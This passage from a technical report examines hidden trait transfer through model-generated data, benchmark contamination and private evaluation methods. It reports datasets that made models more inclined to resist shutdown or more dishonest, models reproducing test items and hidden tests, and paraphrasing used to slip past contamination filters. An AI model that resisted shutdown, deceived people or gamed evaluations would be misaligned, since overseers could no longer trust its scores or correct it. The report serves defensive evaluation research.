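Results from Hu and colleagues show how weak evidence accumulates over many sequences. On number sequences held back from the search, the average loss, which is lower when a model predicts the data better, was 0.516 with the default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt, which had produced the sequences. Even if that difference of 0.106 applied only once per sequence, one sequence would favour the teacher's prompt over the default by a factor of only 1.11, but 10,000 sequences would favour it by a factor of about e^1,060.

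The publisher could reduce ε for the whole file to 1 by giving each record an ε of 0.0001. That would limit the trait, but it would also make the file nearly independent of what the teacher wrote, so a student could learn almost nothing useful from it.

A developer could instead apply DP while training the teacher, treating everything one person contributed as the unit of protection. This would limit what the model memorises from any one person, and the limit would extend to every answer it later writes because DP guarantees survive post-processing. But the model could still learn patterns that many people's data share, and its abilities depend on such patterns. DP also would not limit a preference for owls that comes from a system prompt, since no person in the training data supplied it.

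### Testing a release by training a student

The closest equivalent to an attack test is to train a student model on the candidate release and compare it with a control model. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on synthetic emails to look for planted records. A publisher of model outputs would instead look for changes in the student's ability and behaviour.

People often can't tell from reading a dataset how it will change a model trained on it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary questions and answers. When machine-learning researchers read some of them and tried to pick a behaviour the data caused, they were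 right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues also mention a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that this dataset had made the model more dishonest.

These side effects depend less on a shared base model. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% produced the behaviour in all five other models trained on them. A publisher could therefore use a student test to anticipate side effects in models it has not tried, although the share fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

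A reasonable test, based on these experiments, would have five steps:

1. Collect a comparison model's answers to the same prompts as in the release.
2. Fine-tune several students on each set with the same settings, including some that share the teacher's base model and some that don't.
3. Repeat this with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and test the students under several system prompts.
4. Measure abilities and behaviours that have no obvious connection to the release.
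5. Check whether the gap between the two groups of students is larger than the differences within each group.

The last step matters because results vary widely between repeated runs. In the French experiment, three students of similarly trained teachers answered in French on 15.0% to 38.8% of the questions with women's names. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also change other traits in the student, so the fourth step has to cover a wide range of traits.

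Choosing a control is the hardest part. In the experiments, researchers add the trait themselves, so they can use the same model without the trait as the control. A developer looking for an unknown trait has no version of the model without it. It could use an earlier version or another company's model, but then the two groups of students would also differ in style and general ability. For abilities, the most useful control is a student trained on the best open data available, because the difference between that student and one trained on the new data measures what the release would add.

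A student could also have a trait that a test fails to detect. Dubiński and colleagues used 64 games for each test, and a student that never cheats in 64 games could still have a true cheating rate as high as about 4.6%. A test could reveal the French habit only if some of its questions included women's names. A trait that appears only in response to a deliberately obscure trigger would be almost impossible to find this way.

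The publisher can also search the data directly. Hu and colleagues' method looks for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the dataset. In tests covering four animals, it produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it was less reliable when the researchers had created the trait by altering the model's internal activity instead of prompting it.

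If a test finds a trait, some changes to the release may weaken it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, and so does paraphrasing. The paraphrases should come from a model other than the teacher, because in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher's own faithful paraphrases strongly passed on two of five animal preferences.

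Publishing only text, without the teacher's probabilities, also helps limit what passes to the student. With text alone, the French habit appeared only after 50 times as many number sequences, and a numerical prediction skill that Dubiński and colleagues tested did not pass at all. However, the letter-counting skill did pass through 11,000 ordinary written answers.

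## Evaluation data and synthetic test items

A developer who trains a student model to check a release has to test the student on questions it has not seen. Anyone comparing AI models also needs questions the models have not seen. A set of test questions, or benchmark, can therefore be confidential even if it describes no real person.

### What is confidential in an evaluation set

The test items and their answers are usually the main things to keep secret, because a model trained on them can score well by recall. For a programming task, the answer includes the hidden tests, which are programs that check the model's code and should be kept from the model.

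Some evaluation sets contain other sensitive material. Questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous to publish, and tasks drawn from real conversations can expose the users who supplied them. A developer can check for such exposure with the tests for synthetic text described earlier.

### How contamination happens

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items reach training data: copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, instruction datasets with similar questions, and deliberate cheating. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that a synthetic dataset generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A developer who publishes model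 outputs may therefore spread test items without knowing it.

The effect of training on test items varies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. But a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples scored higher than both, at 61.2%. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that deliberately training a French-English model on test sets helped less than its developers had expected. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that even a single copy of the test set had a measurable effect on small models.

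SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark that a leading developer has abandoned partly because of contamination. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem that programmers had already fixed in a public software project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. OpenAI had a model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some of them. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its identification number.

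The other reason is that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%). The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 95 failures, so many of those may have been on faulty tasks. Contamination makes this worse. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes, but an equally able model that had not been trained on them would probably have failed.

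OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

More recent evidence of contamination is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving open base models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set in order, with their answers and a typo from the original. Over many prompts, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

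Hidden tests can leak as well. One task requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

### Canary strings and overlap filters

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file, so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks included the same string.

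Canary strings work only if everyone who copies the items also copies the string and developers filter for it. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. This shows that they trained on text containing it, but that text could have been a discussion of canary strings rather than a test file. A planted record gives an auditor clearer evidence because the auditor knows exactly where it was.

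According to the post, Google chooses to search for the text of the test questions rather than filter for canary strings. A Google employee argues in the comments that this is stronger because it also catches questions quoted without the string. The post's author replies that filtering for both would be better, since the string also marks related documents that don't quote a question. That seems right, because each method catches documents that the other misses, and the string is easy to search for.

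Filters that search for the questions themselves usually look for shared runs of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes cutting each test question into overlapping 50-character strings and labelling the question "dirty" if at least 80% of them appear in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports searching for shared runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrased or translated items.

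### Rewritten items as partial synthesis

An evaluator might hope to publish rewritten items and keep the originals secret. This is a form of partial synthesis, and what it protects depends on which parts the evaluator replaces, as in this invented example:

| Version | Text | Answer | Longest run of words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A vet treats 12 cows in the morning and 9 in the afternoon. Each treatment takes 10 minutes. How many hours does she spend treating cows? | 3.5 | – |
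| New wording | Before lunch, a farm vet sees 12 cattle, then 9 more by evening, spending 10 minutes on each. What is her total in hours? | 3.5 | 2 words |
| New numbers | A vet treats 14 cows in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. Each treatment takes 15 minutes. How many hours does she spend treating cows? | 6 | 9 words |

If a test item is only reworded, anyone can still work out from the new version that the original's answer is 3.5, much as replacing a respondent's age and occupation would leave her response about relapse in the file. Changing the numbers protects the answer but still reveals how to solve the problem. A filter that looks for eight shared words removes the version with new numbers and keeps the reworded one, even though it reveals the answer.

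Overlap filters can miss reworded test items that greatly inflate a model's scores. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the items in three benchmarks until an overlap filter no longer recognised them, then trained other models on the reworded items. The score of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Translating the items into another language also evaded the filter.

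Overlap filters give no extra weight to the content that determines an answer, just as distance scores on tables gave none to the column that exposed the Dutch respondent. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested the filters on the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched the data for items that would teach a model to solve a particular test problem, whatever the items' wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

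Similarity checks can also raise false alarms, as they do with tables. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts closest in meaning to the test items, excluding duplicates, and its scores barely changed. To separate duplicates from false alarms, they used similarity only to shortlist candidates, then had a language model judge whether each one matched. Yang and colleagues had proposed the same two steps.

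Changing the numbers in test items may not be enough protection either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or close equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Its accuracy did not improve on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there both before and after training.

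This differs from the privacy case, where the consensus panel does not count general patterns as disclosure. A gain on unseen benchmark items is still a problem if it doesn't extend to other tests of the same ability. An evaluator who publishes variants therefore has to consider what a model could learn from them about the whole test, as well as whether they reveal individual answers.

### Comparing scores on original and altered items

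A model that has memorised a benchmark should do worse on altered versions of the same items. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which made this test well known, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and found that most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions.

A lower score can also mean that the new items are harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new items tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

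Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, deal with difficulty by using a clean model as a baseline:

contamination = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for the clean model

Without the second term, the test would have given false alarms on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a passage. The rewording had made the items harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. With the second term, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items showed an effect of 18.7 points, and models trained only on legitimate material showed almost none.

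The method can't detect a model that trained on the paraphrases themselves. Xiao and Cheng detected such models by comparing the paraphrases with newly written items, which serve much the same purpose as a holdout set.

Two rankings of 47 public models, one by scores on original items and one by scores on paraphrased items, had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination seems to have raised most of these models' scores by similar amounts, so comparisons between them were still sound. However, the data came from a 2024 release and covered models that are now old, such as Llama 3.

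*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a much larger disruption among four newer base models. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last. But a model might have solved many of those items without having seen them, so this adjustment can exaggerate the damage. The published figures allow a rough check:

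| Benchmark | Share of items leaked | Score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Implied accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it had not reproduced. It may have memorised those too, in a form that the strict matching missed, or it may have been able to answer most of the questions anyway. The items certainly leaked, but it is unclear whether the leak changed the ranking.

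The same researchers also retested programming agents on 89 tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without a clean model as a baseline, nobody can tell how much of either fall came from the changed tasks being harder.

Newly written items avoid some of these problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes asking three frontier models to fill in a wrong option removed from multiple-choice questions, which is hard without having seen the question before. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so these correct guesses resemble phantom disclosures.

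### Private test sets and the reusable holdout

Another option is to keep the test set private. OpenAI now favours privately written items and recommends password protection for any that developers post. However, each score an evaluator reports reveals something about a private set. Suppose a competition publishes 1,000 yes/no questions and keeps the answers secret. A competitor submits a list of answers, then changes one and submits it again. The change in score shows which of the two answers is right. Repeating this for every question reveals the whole answer key in 1,001 submissions. Developers can do something similar by accident if they keep whichever version of a model scores best.

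Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout that slows this leak. The evaluator has a set of items that developers may see, called the training set, and a private holdout set. It also chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. For each model:

1. The evaluator calculates the model's score on both sets.
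2. It compares the gap between the scores with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, it reports the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 3 points and a budget of 2, four requests might go like this:

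| Model | Training score | Holdout score | Noisy threshold | Reported score | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0 | 70.2 | 3.4 | 71.0 | 2 |
| B | 84.0 | 72.5 | 2.6 | 72.9 | 1 |
| C | 74.0 | 73.1 | 3.1 | 74.0 | 1 |
| D | 90.0 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 73.2 | 0 |

The developers of A and C learn only that their training scores are about right. B and D have overfitted to the training set, so their developers receive a noisy holdout score and use up the budget.

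This is a direct use of differential privacy, with one test item as the unit of privacy in place of one person. For a holdout set of n items, a budget of B and a noise level of σ, the whole series of replies satisfies differential privacy with:

ε = 2B / (σn)

With 10,000 items, a noise level of 0.2 percentage points (σ = 0.002) and a budget of 2, ε is 0.2. With 1,000 items and the same settings, ε is 2. To tune a model to the holdout set, a developer needs replies that depend heavily on those particular items, and the guarantee limits how much any one item can affect the replies. The limit still applies whatever the developer does with the replies, because that is post-processing. Dwork and colleagues prove that a model designed using these replies should score about the same on the holdout set as on fresh items of the same kind.

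The proof assumes that the holdout items are independent random draws from the population of tasks the evaluator cares about, but benchmark makers often select items for difficulty. It also assumes that information about the items leaks only through the replies, so it gives no guarantee if the items are in the training data. If the training set is contaminated, most models will have a large gap and quickly exhaust the budget.

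The formal guarantee also requires far more items than most benchmarks have. For the theorem to guarantee with 95% confidence that 100 replies are all accurate to within 5 points, an evaluator with a budget of 10 would need about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter privacy parameters are possible, but an evaluator with 1,000 items would still be relying on the method's design, because the proof would not cover a holdout set that small.

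### Private evaluations on hosted systems

Thresholdout limits what the scores reveal about a holdout set, but the developer may also see the questions. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the developer's ordinary interface sends every question to the developer in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody keeps them by mistake. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as risking the developer's intellectual property.

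*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Google in which AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed. The pilot used a secure enclave, which encrypts everything in a computer's memory so that the operator can't read it. The developer and the evaluator both approve the code before it runs and agree in advance who will receive the results. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, and both sides check it before the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions.

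This arrangement resembles a verification server, but a verification server protects only one party's data, while the enclave has to protect the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The enclave doesn't limit what the results reveal. If the developer receives exact scores from repeated tests, it can learn about the questions in the same way as the competitor with the answer key, so the evaluator may still need to add noise or set a budget.

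The pilot also relied more on trust than "double-blind" suggests. Google couldn't run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not fully inspect or check automatically. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's fingerprint. The setup still makes an accidental leak much less likely than sending the questions through an ordinary interface, but an evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would want someone other than Google to verify the fingerprint.

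### Hazardous items

The prompts in the AVERI test covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. The companies that supplied them worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and even the working groups that helped design the benchmark generally did not see the prompts.

Re-identification measures cannot show whether a test item on a hazardous topic is safe to publish. A question about making a toxin has no respondent and no key variables, so a statistical agency's risk measures would not apply to it. Rewriting the question to avoid an overlap filter does not remove the hazard. Differential privacy would limit the influence of each original item on a synthetic test set, but the set could still reproduce a dangerous method that appears in many of those items.

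A subject expert has to judge what the material would let a reader do that they could not do already. The expert has to check the answer key, the grading notes and the models' replies as well as the questions, because a vague question can have a dangerously specific answer. The expert also has to consider the items together, because five questions about separate stages of a process might each be harmless but amount to instructions as a set, much as the brewery totals were safe until a reader combined them.

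Hazardous items also need protection for longer than ordinary ones. The owner of a mathematics problem loses little by publishing it once it has leaked into training data, but a leaked question about a toxin may still be dangerous for more people to read, even if it may no longer be useful as a test.
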